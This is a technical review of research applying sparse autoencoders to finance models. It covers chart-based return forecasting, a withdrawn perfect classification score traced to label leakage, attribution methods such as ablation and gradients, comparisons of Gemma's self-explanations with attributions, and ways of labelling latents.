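Hui Chen is also the first author of *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026), which applies SAEs to pictures. Chen, Liu and colleagues draw a stock's last 20 trading days as a chart with price bars, a moving average and trading volume. DINOv2-S, a vision model trained on ordinary photographs, turns the chart into 384 numbers. They fine-tune the model on charts from 1993 to 1999 so that charts followed by similar returns get similar numbers. To forecast a stock's return over the next five days, they average the returns that followed the 1,000 most similar past charts.

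From 2001 to 2025, buying the top tenth of stocks each week and shorting the bottom tenth gives an equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 6.37, or 4.12 after trading costs of 0.1% for large stocks and 0.2% for the others. The forecasts used to rank the stocks come from the 384 dense numbers. The SAE, with 16,384 latents, is used afterwards to explain which charts the model treats as similar, so these results don't show how well the latents predict. A linear model on the same 384 numbers does nearly as well as the search for similar charts, and it would be the natural baseline for any forecast made from the latents.

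To find latents worth explaining, Chen, Liu and colleagues compressed the latents into 500 combinations and, each year, fit a regression from these to the direction of the next five-day return. They then spread the fitted weights back over the individual latents and ranked the latents by their share of the total weight. For each of the top 100, they looked at charts from the strongest 5% of its activations and kept the latent if those charts consistently shared a visible characteristic, which left 30. GPT-5.6 wrote a short description of each remaining latent's charts and sorted the 30 latents into 11 "visual states", such as "Sustained Uptrend", "Late Breakdown" and "Isolated Upward Spike" (a quiet stretch broken by one jump that soon reverses).

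For 70 of the hundred latents most closely tied to returns, people could not find a consistent pattern in the charts that activate them most strongly. Anyone interpreting the 11 states would want to know how much of the regression's weight is on those 70. The descriptions of the other 30 are also based on their strongest activations, and GPT-5.6 did not have to predict which new charts would activate a latent.

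Chen, Liu and colleagues test in two further ways whether the 11 states matter to the forecasts. In one test, they remove the stocks that most strongly activate a state, up to a tenth of the market, and form the portfolio from the rest. Removing the stocks for "Isolated Upward Spike" lowers the Sharpe ratio the most, to 5.90. The ratio rises for four states, reaching 6.64 when the stocks for "Accelerating Downtrend" are removed. They conclude that no single state accounts for much of the performance. Removing a random tenth of the stocks would show how much the ratio changes just because the market is smaller.

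The other test shifts the vector of the current chart away from one latent's direction and searches for similar charts again. The effects are much larger. At the strongest setting, shifting away from a latent in the "High-Volatility Range" state cuts the Sharpe ratio to 2.32, and the average over four latents, one from each of the most influential states, is 3.45. The same test on a comparison group of 11 latents, chosen to match patterns that finance researchers had already named, such as upward momentum, gives an average of 4.72. (One latent is in both groups.) Shifting away from latents that were not selected using returns therefore also lowers the Sharpe ratio considerably, so part of the drop may come from pushing the vector into a region where few real charts lie. A shift of the same length in a random direction would show how much.

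The search for similar charts also offers an explanation, because each forecast comes with the dated charts it is based on. It has the same problem as the news latents. An analyst could look through ten past charts, but forecasts based on ten have a Sharpe ratio of 3.59, compared with 6.37 for forecasts based on a thousand.

### A perfect score that came from the labels

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step while updating a running memory, to predict five-day stock returns for 50 large US firms, using data from 2004 to 2025. They decomposed the model's internal states using SAEs with 1,024 latents, then used a classifier on the latents to identify whether the market was rising, falling or moving sideways. They withdraw the perfect F1 score of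 1.00 that an earlier version of the paper reported for this classifier.

The classifier's perfect score required both the network's inputs and its training to carry information about the phases. A statistical model had defined the phases from four market variables, including the yield curve and the market's excess return, and the network received closely related variables as inputs. The network had also been trained partly to predict the phase. When Roy and colleagues removed three of the overlapping inputs and switched off that part of the training, the score dropped to 0.398. With either the overlapping inputs or the phase training alone, the score was no higher than about 0.40.

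They also tested a second set of phases, built from indicators the network never received. The scores below are F1 averaged equally over the three phases.

| Input to the classifier | Original phases | Independent phases |
|---|---|---|
| Raw market data | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Dense internal state | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Latents | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Latents of an untrained network | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

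On the original phases, the latents beat the dense state, as they do with news alerts. But so do the latents of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about markets. Some of the advantage may come from the way an SAE rearranges its input, although the gaps are small and have no standard errors. Boosted trees, usually a strong method, scored only 0.121, which is another reason not to rely on small differences between the rows. The raw data did best, so the network added nothing useful for this task. Comparing only the latents and the dense state would not have shown this.

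Even 0.398 may be inflated, because the original phases depend partly on the 20-day volatility of the S&P 500, and recent S&P volatility was still among the network's inputs. On the independent phases, every method is close to the random baseline.

A few latents track something recognisable. The activation of latent 229 has a 0.79 correlation with the St. Louis Fed's financial stress index, which was not an input. Roy and colleagues suspect that the latent mostly encodes volatility, which rises and falls with financial stress. They found the correlation by comparing many latents with several indicators, and slow-moving series often correlate by chance, so it needs checking on later years.

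The correlation also doesn't measure forecast quality. The network's return predictions have an $R^2$ of about −0.008 on the full data, slightly worse than always predicting the average.

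## Finding which latents drive a decision

Latent 229 of the Mamba network correlates closely with financial stress, but this doesn't show whether the network uses the latent to forecast returns. Papers use "importance" for both a latent's relation to the outcome and its effect on the model's output, but only its effect on the output can explain a decision.

### Scores based on the outcome

The earnings-call study ranks latents by F-test, which measures a latent's relation to the outcome, and by tree importance, which measures how useful the latent is to decision trees. Neither ranking depends on the regression that makes the forecast.

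Some researchers instead compare a latent's activations across the cells of a confusion matrix (a table of predicted against actual classes). This identifies latents that correlate with an error, but those latents may not cause it.

### Weights, contributions and ablation

The weights of a logistic regression do belong to the model that makes the forecast. In a made-up example, a regression predicts positive earnings surprises from three latents, labelled "new orders", "cost pressures" and "share buybacks". The weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, and the intercept is −0.4. In one call the activations are 2, 1 and 0, so the log-odds are

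$$-0.4 + 0.8 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

and the probability of a positive surprise is $1/(1+e^{-0.7})$, or 0.67.

A latent's weight is the change in the log-odds when its activation rises by one, and it is the same for every call. The latent's contribution to the forecast for a particular call is its weight times its activation in that call. The buyback latent contributes nothing here because its activation is zero, but it would contribute the most in a call that discussed buybacks at length and never mentioned new orders. A global ranking by weight therefore may not explain an individual forecast. Chen and colleagues rank their news latents by absolute weight, which also hides whether a latent raises or lowers the predicted probability of a positive return.

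Ablation means setting a latent to a fixed value and recomputing the output. The fixed value is usually zero or the latent's average over many documents, and the choice can reverse the explanation:

| Latent | Weight × activation | Probability with the latent at zero | Average activation | Probability with the latent at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New orders | 1.6 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| Cost pressures | −0.5 | 0.77 | 3 | 0.43 |
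| Share buybacks | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.73 |

This call's talk of cost pressures lowers the forecast compared with a call that never mentions costs. But the average call contains three times as much talk of cost pressures. Compared with that average, the small amount in this call is the main reason for the positive forecast, ahead of new orders. The buybacks latent, though inactive on this call, also matters in the comparison with the average because the executives said less about buybacks than usual.

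An analyst would probably want to know how an earnings call differs from a normal one, so a better baseline for each latent's sum over the call is its average across calls. Zero is a natural baseline for a single token, where most latents are inactive, but many latents will have a sum above zero in almost any call.

### Copies, correlated latents and units

Suppose the SAE had split the new-orders latent into two identical copies, each with a weight of 0.4. Every forecast would stay the same, but each copy would contribute 0.8 instead of 1.6. Removing one copy would lower the probability to 0.48 instead of 0.29. A ranking by absolute weight would put cost pressures first, at 0.5.

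Fitting a regression tends to split weight between copies like this. A penalty on squared weights is 0.64 for a single weight of 0.8 but 0.32 for two weights of 0.4. A penalty on absolute weights is 0.8 for any split, so it doesn't determine which copy gets the weight. Latents that are strongly correlated but not identical also split the weight. Adding the contributions of both copies gives 1.6 again, but doing this with real latents requires knowing which ones belong together.

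Ablation measures how much the existing regression relies on a latent. Deleting the latent and retraining instead tests whether it has information that the others lack. If two latents were copies of each other and someone deleted one and refitted the regression, the other would take over most of its weight and the forecast would barely change, even if the original regression relied heavily on the deleted latent.

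A latent's weight also depends on the scale of its activations. If the new-orders activation were 0.2 instead of 2, with a weight of 8 instead of 0.8, the contribution would still be 1.6, but the latent would look ten times as important if ranked by weight. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its latent's activations makes the weights comparable. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled their latents before ranking them, so some of the top ten may rank there because their activations are small.

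### Tracing a language model's forecast

Many layers lie between a latent inside a language model and the model's answer, so no single weight connects them. Researchers instead use the gradient, which is the change in the output per unit of change in the latent, starting from the model's current state. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all latents, while ablation needs a separate run for each one.

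Chen and colleagues apply this to Gemma's forecasts from *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2000 and 2021. They give Gemma each article fourteen times, each time asking about a different economic quantity, and it has to answer "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain" with a single letter. From the probabilities of the first two answers they compute a log ratio $\ell$, and then the contribution $c_j$ of each latent:

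$$\ell = \log\frac{p(\text{increase})}{p(\text{decrease})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_t f_{jt}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_{jt}}$$

Here $f_{jt}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at token $t$ of the article. A latent contributes only at tokens where it fires and the answer is sensitive to it. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the log-odds is the weight, so the formula reduces to weight times activation. The ratio leaves out "uncertain", so it doesn't capture a latent that only makes Gemma more likely to give that answer.

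Chen and colleagues average the contributions over each month's articles and combine them into scores for the 46 topics. They then take the absolute value of each monthly score, add up the scores within five broad themes, and calculate each theme's share of the total. These are the results they highlight:

| Quantity | Leading theme | Share of total | Main topics within the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
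| AAA bond rate | Financial markets | 31% | Fixed income 60% |
| Real consumption | Macroeconomics | 34% | GDP 48%, quantitative easing 24% |
| Real nonresidential investment | Corporate finance | 61% | Investments 48%, capital expenditure 21% |

The leading themes are plausible, but themes with more topics get larger shares by default. Corporate finance has 13 of the 46 topics, so it would get 28% if every topic had the same score. Its 61% share for business investment is far above that baseline, but its 30% share for real consumption, where it ranks second, is close to it. Macroeconomics and financial markets have nine topics each, so each would get 20% by default.

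The shares also depend on how the paper combines latents. A topic's score is a weighted average over its latents, not a sum. Suppose one topic has 2 latents that each contribute 0.3, and another has 30 that each contribute 0.04. The second topic contributes twice as much in total (1.2 against 0.6), but with equal weights the first scores 0.3 and the second 0.04, so the first topic's share is 88%. Opposite contributions also cancel out, so a topic that pushes Gemma towards "increase" on half of a month's articles and equally hard towards "decrease" on the rest scores zero for that month.

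The paper also includes maps of which latents are unusually active when Gemma answers different questions about one article. For an article about a bank losing a client, the maps highlight passive investing when the question is about the S&P 500 and human resources when it is about employment. Chen and colleagues relate the second result to the job cuts mentioned in the article. But the question comes after the article in the prompt, and Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activations on the article's tokens are identical for every question. The differences in the maps must come from later tokens, which include the name of the quantity being asked about. A latent that fires on the word "employment" would be enough to produce such a difference.

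The gradient contributions don't have this problem, because they are calculated only over the article's tokens. The activations on those tokens are the same for both questions, so any difference in the contributions comes from how strongly the latents influence each answer.

### Gemma's own stated reasons

Researchers often ask a language model to explain its forecast. To compare such explanations with the attributions, Chen and colleagues gave Gemma each article with a numbered list of topics and asked it to pick the relevant ones and assign them weights totaling 100. For each economic quantity, they then correlated Gemma's average weights with the average absolute value of the gradient-based scores across the 46 topics.

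The correlation is statistically significant for ten of the fourteen quantities. The exceptions are state and local government consumption, residential investment, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the AAA bond rate. The abstract calls this a "stark disconnect", while the main text says more cautiously that the accounts agree only partially.

A correlation can be statistically significant here and still be weak. With 46 topics, a correlation of about 0.25 is significant at the 10% level, the loosest the paper marks. At that size, one account explains about 6% of the variation in the other. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Even a high correlation would show only that the two accounts emphasise the same topics on average. Gemma could still give the wrong reasons for most individual articles.

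When Gemma's self-explanation disagrees with the attributions, the self-explanation isn't necessarily wrong. The attributions depend on the topic labels and on the averaging described above. Gemma also makes a new prediction when it lists its reasons, under a longer prompt, so the reasons may belong to a different answer. One test would be to ablate the topics Gemma names and, separately, the topics with the largest attributions, then compare how much each ablation changes the answer. The paper doesn't report such a test.

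### What the gradient misses

Gradient times activation is a first-order approximation of the effect of setting a latent to zero. It treats the gradient as constant between the latent's current activation and zero. Suppose a later layer computes $\max(0, f - 1.5)$ from a latent with activation $f = 2$. The output is 0.5 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation gives 2, but ablating the latent lowers the output by only 0.5.

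The approximation can also miss a latent entirely. If a later layer computes $\min(f_1 + f_2, 1)$ and both latents are at 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Ablating one latent also changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1, but ablating both lowers the output to 0.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how often such problems matter. They used four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, on short tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two numbers. When ablating a latent changed the log-probability of the answer, the gradient had predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. They also steered the models by pushing the internal vector along a latent's direction. The gradient nearly always predicted the right sign when the push was scaled to the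 latent's highest observed activation, but most predictions were off by more than half when the push was five times larger.

These results make Chen and colleagues' attributions more credible, since two of the four models were versions of Gemma 2. But the tasks were short and had a known answer. No one has tested whether the gradients are equally reliable for a long news article and a vague economic question. Ablating the "investments" and "capital expenditure" latents would test this directly.

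The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. Guo and colleagues show that multiplying a latent's average activation by its average gradient can give a very different result from averaging the products, especially if the latent rarely fires. The model may be unusually sensitive to the latent on just the texts where it fires. Chen and colleagues avoid this error by multiplying at each token before averaging.

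### Attributing part of the decision to the SAE's error

The gradient can also divide the output among the latents, the decoder's bias and the SAE's error $e$. If $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the internal vector $x$, then at each token

$$x \cdot \nabla\ell = \sum_j f_j\,(d_j \cdot \nabla\ell) + b_{dec} \cdot \nabla\ell + e \cdot \nabla\ell$$

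Chen and colleagues report only the part of the sum that belongs to the 7,278 labelled latents. Computing the last term, the error's contribution, would take one extra dot product per token and would show how much of the forecast comes through the error, which has no label. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) include the error when they trace a model's behaviour through several layers. Their diagrams show each error separately beside the latents, with its own estimated effect.

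The usual measures of reconstruction quality can't replace this figure. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) constructs two reconstructions with the same squared error and the same number of firing latents. One distorts a regression's predictions of one target but not of a second, and the other does the reverse. Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term that rewards preserving such predictions. In three paired comparisons, the term reduced the distortion by 10.6–11.4% and left the reconstruction error nearly unchanged.

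The finding applies to regressions fitted after the SAE, as in the earnings-call study. That study's smaller SAE explains 75% of the variance, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much information about earnings the other 25% contains. Deshpande's new SAEs did worse, though, on a task that involves identifying the indirect object of a sentence, when the original GPT-2 layers received the reconstruction as input.

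### Ablation in finished text classifiers

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) use ClassifSAE, an SAE designed to explain an already trained text classifier, and test its latents mainly by ablation. They train it on one vector per text, taken from the token the classifier uses to make its prediction, so it needs no pooling. The SAE has twice as many latents as the vector has coordinates, and ten are active for each text.

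Le Bail and colleagues train a small linear classifier alongside the SAE. The classifier receives only a subset of the latents and learns to reproduce the language model's decisions, including the wrong ones. This pushes the information behind those decisions into that subset. A penalty also discourages any latent from firing on more than 10% of texts. For the evaluation, they look for 20 latents in the subset and set all others to zero.

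They compare ClassifSAE with four other ways of finding 20 directions. One uses logistic regression to pick latents from an ordinary TopK SAE. Independent component analysis (ICA) separates the vector into statistically independent parts. ConceptSHAP looks for directions that together preserve the model's predictions, and HI-Concept adds a loss term that favors directions whose removal changes the prediction. The classifiers are seven language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, each applied to four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment.

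To measure a latent's effect, Le Bail and colleagues remove it by setting it to zero, then record the change in accuracy, the share of verdicts that flip, and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities). In the worked example, removing the new-orders latent flips the verdict and gives a distance of 0.38, while removing the cost-pressures latent gives a distance of 0.10 and doesn't flip the verdict. The first four columns of numbers below show how often removing a method's latent flips the verdict when that latent is active, averaged over the tasks. The last column shows the share of texts on which an average latent is active.

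| Method | BERT | GPT-J 6B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Active texts, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 25% |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 26.2% | 16.4% | 7.3% | 61% |
| TopK SAE | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.6% | 16.0% | 42% |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 12.0% | 11.3% | 17.6% | 10% |

Le Bail and colleagues (Findings of EACL, March 2026) conclude that ClassifSAE has the second-strongest effects, after HI-Concept. ClassifSAE beats the ordinary SAE on six of the seven models and beats HI-Concept on Llama. It also trains much faster than HI-Concept, taking 14 minutes instead of 84 for Llama on the news task.

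The ranking depends on which texts the average covers. Le Bail and colleagues distinguish a global effect, averaged over all texts, from a conditional effect, averaged over the texts where the latent is active. The table gives conditional effects, which avoid understating the influence of latents that are rarely active but have a large effect when they are. Multiplying each method's flip rate on Llama by its share of active texts gives a rough global rate of 1.8% for ClassifSAE and 4.5% for HI-Concept, which reverses their conditional ranking. The conditional rate is the relevant one for explaining a single decision, while the global rate is better for finding what the classifier relies on overall.

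Both rates describe a slightly altered classifier. Le Bail and colleagues compare the reconstruction with and without the latent, and both versions omit the SAE's error and all the latents outside the subset. On Llama, the altered classifier's output matches the original's on 96% of texts. Adding only the latent's change to the original vector, as Guo and colleagues do, would measure the latent's effect in the original classifier.

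Le Bail and colleagues also measure the similarity in meaning between the texts that activate a latent, using a separate model that compares sentences. They report that ClassifSAE always does best on this measure, but ConceptSHAP scores slightly higher in their own averages for Llama. Similar texts make a latent easier to label, but they don't show that any particular label is right.

### Removing latents in groups

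Even at Llama's highest rate in the table, removing an active latent leaves the verdict unchanged about five times out of six. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case in an image classifier. The study suppressed each selected latent throughout the 50 images that activated it most. No prediction changed, although the classifier's evidence for its answer sometimes weakened slightly.

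A latent may have a weak effect because the model doesn't use it or because other latents carry the same information. Removing several latents together helps distinguish these cases. Le Bail and colleagues assigned each latent to the news topic on which it was most active, then removed the most active 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of each topic's latents from a 1-billion-parameter classifier. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily as they removed more latents. With the ordinary SAE, accuracy fell less at first but was about as low once they had removed all of a topic's latents. The ordinary SAE's latents apparently carried overlapping information, like the two copies in the worked example.

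Removing enough latents will damage almost any decision, so a drop in accuracy after removing a group doesn't by itself show that the group's shared topic had anything to do with the decision. A useful comparison would be removing a random group of the same size and similar total activation.

### Latents that predict without driving, and the reverse

Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Latent 102779 ranked first among the 39 latents that a statistical importance score selected for the task, but Guo and colleagues found that ablating it barely changed the probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates that a top-ranked latent can have little effect but doesn't show how often this happens.

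Guo and colleagues also give a minimal example, in which a model receives two identical inputs and uses only the second. The first input predicts the output perfectly, so a regression on it gives a slope of 1, but changing it has no effect. More texts in which the two inputs match would not show which one the model uses. Finding out requires changing one input while holding the other fixed, or taking the gradient.

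A model can also rely on something irrelevant to the right answer. Le Bail and colleagues describe a news report about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball, which their classifier labeled as world news instead of sports. Of the three active ClassifSAE latents, two were associated with sports and one with world events. The world-events latent responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the news agency's tag, and they conclude that it led to the error. Removing that latent and checking whether the classification changed to sports would test their conclusion.

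A latent can improve the forecast even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the activations of a "supply shortages" latent add up to 30 over an earnings call, with 10 from real trouble and 20 from routine remarks, which are more numerous in longer calls. A second latent fires only on the routine remarks and adds up to 20. It is unrelated to earnings, so an F-test would probably discard it. But a regression can subtract it from the first latent to recover the 10 that matters, and the forecast would be worse without it. An analyst who saw "routine remarks" listed with a large negative weight might take such remarks for a bad sign, when the weight only corrects for the length of the call.

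## How latents are given labels

The latents in the worked examples came with correct labels, but a real SAE produces only numbered latents, and someone has to find out what each one responds to. Most published labels come from a language model that is given passages on which the latent fires. Other labeling methods start from a list of topics or from the latent's effect on the model's output.

### From passages to a label

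Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of general text through each language model, 256 tokens at a time, and recorded when each latent fired. For each latent, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, marking the tokens where the latent fired and listing its activations on them. Llama wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common, which became the label. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200.

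Neuronpedia, the website where the earnings-call study found its labels, stores each label with the names of the method and model that produced it. Visitors can search its collection of more than 50 million latents and other vectors by the wording of their labels. One of Neuronpedia's own methods, *np_max-act*, gives the labelling model only the 24 tokens around each of a latent's top activations.

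The quality of a label also depends on the model that writes it. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. The paper compared labels by having a language model write texts to fit each one and checking whether the latent fired on those texts. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the default labels scored 21 out of 100, while labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40 and labels by GPT-5 scored 39. Claude's labels scored higher than the default ones in all six layers tested, and GPT-5's in five.

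One latent has the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about HTML, written to fit this label, did not activate it. A text written from a narrower label, which mentions the programming language Dart, produced an activation of 135.5, well above the latent's listed maximum of 80.6. He et al. chose this example to promote their own labelling method, but it shows that a plausible label can be much too broad. One of the labels in the earnings-call study, "Financial terms and references to wealth or monetary values", could be too broad in the same way.

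### Strong and weak activations

A latent's strongest activations are the easiest to describe, but they can be unrepresentative. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and specific, but often failed to cover passages where the latent fired weakly. Labels written from examples of all strengths covered more of those passages, but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

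A latent might have an activation of 10 on breaches of loan covenants (conditions a borrower must meet), 3 on other text about loans and 1 on other agreements. Its strongest examples would suggest the label "breaches of loan covenants", while examples of all strengths might suggest "business and legal terms". A better label would be "agreements, especially loans, and most strongly breached covenants", but a labelling model told to be concise may not write it.

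Suppose that in one earnings call, this latent fires at 10 on 2 tokens about covenant breaches, at 3 on 20 other tokens and at 1 on another 100. Its activations sum to 20 + 60 + 100 = 180, and the breaches account for only 11% of that. Another call could reach 180 without mentioning a breach.

Checking the label against more of the latent's strongest examples would not reveal this problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, criticise existing tests with human raters for typically using only the strongest examples. Training a model to write better labels doesn't necessarily help either. The method of He and colleagues rewards a labelling model when texts written from its label activate the latent, but it scores each label by the single highest activation, which again favours whatever the latent responds to most strongly.

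Short excerpts also hide patterns that span longer passages. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to work poorly for latents that stay active over longer contexts. In an earnings call, such a latent might respond to an executive avoiding a question for several minutes, which a 32-token excerpt would not show.

One could label what the classifier receives by sampling excerpts from earnings calls in proportion to how much they add to the sum. In the example above, about one excerpt in nine would concern a covenant breach. The labelling model could also read excerpts from calls of similar length with a low sum, which would help it leave anything common to all calls out of the label.

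### How the corpus shapes the label

Before researchers began using SAEs on language models, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a unit can seem to have a different meaning in each corpus. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron (one coordinate of the dense representation). For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006", and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket or a case.

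The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, so anyone who used only one corpus could have written a confident label that missed the others. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the ten with the highest activations or ten selected at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. But they also both found one in 82% of the top-ten sets for random directions in BERT's internal space. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

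Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of the internal space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be similar to one another, and they vary by corpus. However, for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four corpora as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, the figure was between 23% and 30%.

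SAE latents may keep their meaning across corpora better than BERT's neurons do, but they can still fire on something in earnings calls that is rare in general text. Latent 2401 in the earnings-call study is labeled "references to awards and achievements". In general text, this probably means prizes and medals, but in an earnings call an "award" is often a contract the firm has won or shares granted to its executives. A new contract could plausibly precede a positive surprise, but a share grant probably wouldn't. The study had already computed this latent's activations on thousands of transcripts, so listing the passages where it fires would have taken little extra work.

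A list of latents from Tatsat and Shater suggests that the problem is real. They selected 15 latents of a small Gemma model as relevant to finance, based on how strongly the latents fired and on a review of their labels. One is labelled "phrases related to financial terms and information" and has an average activation of 10.8, but others are labelled as responding to website administration and to cholesterol-lowering drugs. The cholesterol latent has an average activation of 1.13, higher than the 1.01 of a latent for "financial markets, funds, and investments". It may have fired on news about drug companies, or its label may not fit financial text. Reading the passages where it fired would show which explanation is correct.

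The corpus also limits which latents can get a label. In the sample Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of the latents in the larger SAEs for Gemma 2 9B never fired, and another 15% fired no more than 200 times. In a sample closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired. A latent for a specialised accounting term could easily have few examples in the corpus, even if it fires in every earnings call.

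### Starting from the topics

Chen and colleagues avoid general text by choosing their 46 economic topics first. For each topic, they had GPT write short phrases of the kind a financial journalist might use. They ran the phrases through Gemma and recorded $A_{kj}$, the average activation of latent $j$ on the phrases for topic $k$. With $K$ topics, they then calculate

$$\tilde{A}_{kj} = \max\Big(0,\; A_{kj} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k'} A_{k'j}\Big), \qquad \pi_{kj} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{kj}}{\sum_{k'} \tilde{A}_{k'j}}, \qquad s_{kj} = A_{kj}\,\pi_{kj}$$

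The first formula subtracts the latent's average over all topics and sets negative results to zero. The second turns the remainder into shares that add up to 1, which measure how specific the latent is to each topic. The third multiplies activation by specificity, and the latent gets the label of the topic with the highest score. To exclude latents that respond to too many topics, Chen and colleagues also compute a normalised entropy:

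$$H_j = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k \pi_{kj}\log \pi_{kj}$$

The entropy is 0 if one topic has the whole share and 1 if all topics have equal shares. Latents are kept only if their entropy is below 0.6. The table applies the formulas to three made-up latents and three topics: leverage (borrowing), dividends and inflation.

| Latent | Activations | Specificity | Scores | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
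| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 6, 5, 1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 4, 1.67, 0 | 0.58 |
| C | 12, 10, 8 | 1, 0, 0 | 12, 0, 0 | 0 |

All three latents pass the cut-off and get the label "Leverage", but the label fits only latent A. Latent B responds almost as strongly to dividends. Latent C fires strongly on all three topics, but subtracting the average removes what the topics have in common, so C counts as perfectly specific and scores twice as high as A.

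With 46 topics, a latent like C would often fail the cut-off, because small random differences would leave many topics above the average. It could still pass if it fired slightly but consistently more on a few topics. Latents like B pass more easily. As Chen and colleagues note, an entropy of 0.6 corresponds to a latent spread over about ten topics. For example, a latent that fires equally on nine topics and not at all on the other 37 has an entropy of 0.57. A tiny difference in activation would then determine which of the nine labels it gets.

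For each topic, Chen and colleagues keep the highest-scoring latents that together make up 80% of the topic's total score. They use the same scores as weights when combining the latents' contributions to Gemma's forecasts. Latent C would therefore count twice as much as latent A towards "Leverage", although it is less specific to leverage.

Another weakness is that all the topics are economic. Suppose latent A responds to heavy loads of any kind, and would fire at 9 on phrases about weightlifting. If weightlifting were a fourth topic, A's specificity would be 0.25 for leverage and 0.75 for weightlifting, and its label would change. Without such a topic, the procedure can't distinguish a latent for debt from a latent for burdens. The odd "GDP" latents in the stock-return regression could have got their label this way, since phrases about GDP mostly describe growth and contraction. Adding phrases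 about weather, sport and medicine that use similar words would test for this.

The labels, like the selection of latents, don't depend on realised returns. This is an advantage because people who label latents after seeing which ones predict returns may be tempted to find a financial meaning in them. The generated phrases are also short and journalistic, so they resemble the Reuters alerts more than general web text does, though they are less similar to an earnings call.

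### Describing what a latent makes the model say

Tatsat and Shater also tried a method that needs no passages. They gave a small Gemma model the prompt 'What is the meaning of the word "X"?', followed by the start of an answer, and steered the model by raising one latent at the position of the X. The model then completed the definition. They repeated this for all 16,384 of the SAE's latents to get a description of each.

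The model described latent 471 as the credit or financial risk associated with an entity. Latent 2691 is also on Tatsat and Shater's short list of finance-related latents, but its description begins "To give, yield, or produce" and refers to providing information, knowledge or entertainment. They associate it with "financial outputs", although "yield" is the only part of the description that suggests finance. The model was also prompted for the meaning of a word, so it would probably produce a fluent but wrong definition even for a latent that responds to commas.

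Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use the model's output more systematically. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, multiplies the latent's decoder direction $d_j$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the language model uses to score possible next tokens:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_j)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before this last step. The result $w$ has one score for every token in the vocabulary, and GPT-4o mini writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The other method, TokenChange, raises the latent's activation while the model processes 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change the most on average.

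One of their example latents fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but raises the probability of words related to war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the passages or only on the output would be incomplete.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input-based and output-based labels of 100 latents from Gemma Scope. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one, and for the other 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The comparison included only labels that had passed input and output tests, so the labels of untested latents may disagree more often.

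The more useful description depends on how the latent is used. The regressions on earnings calls and news alerts use only the activations. In these regressions, a high value of the "war" latent would mean that the text discusses business competition, so "war" would be a misleading label.

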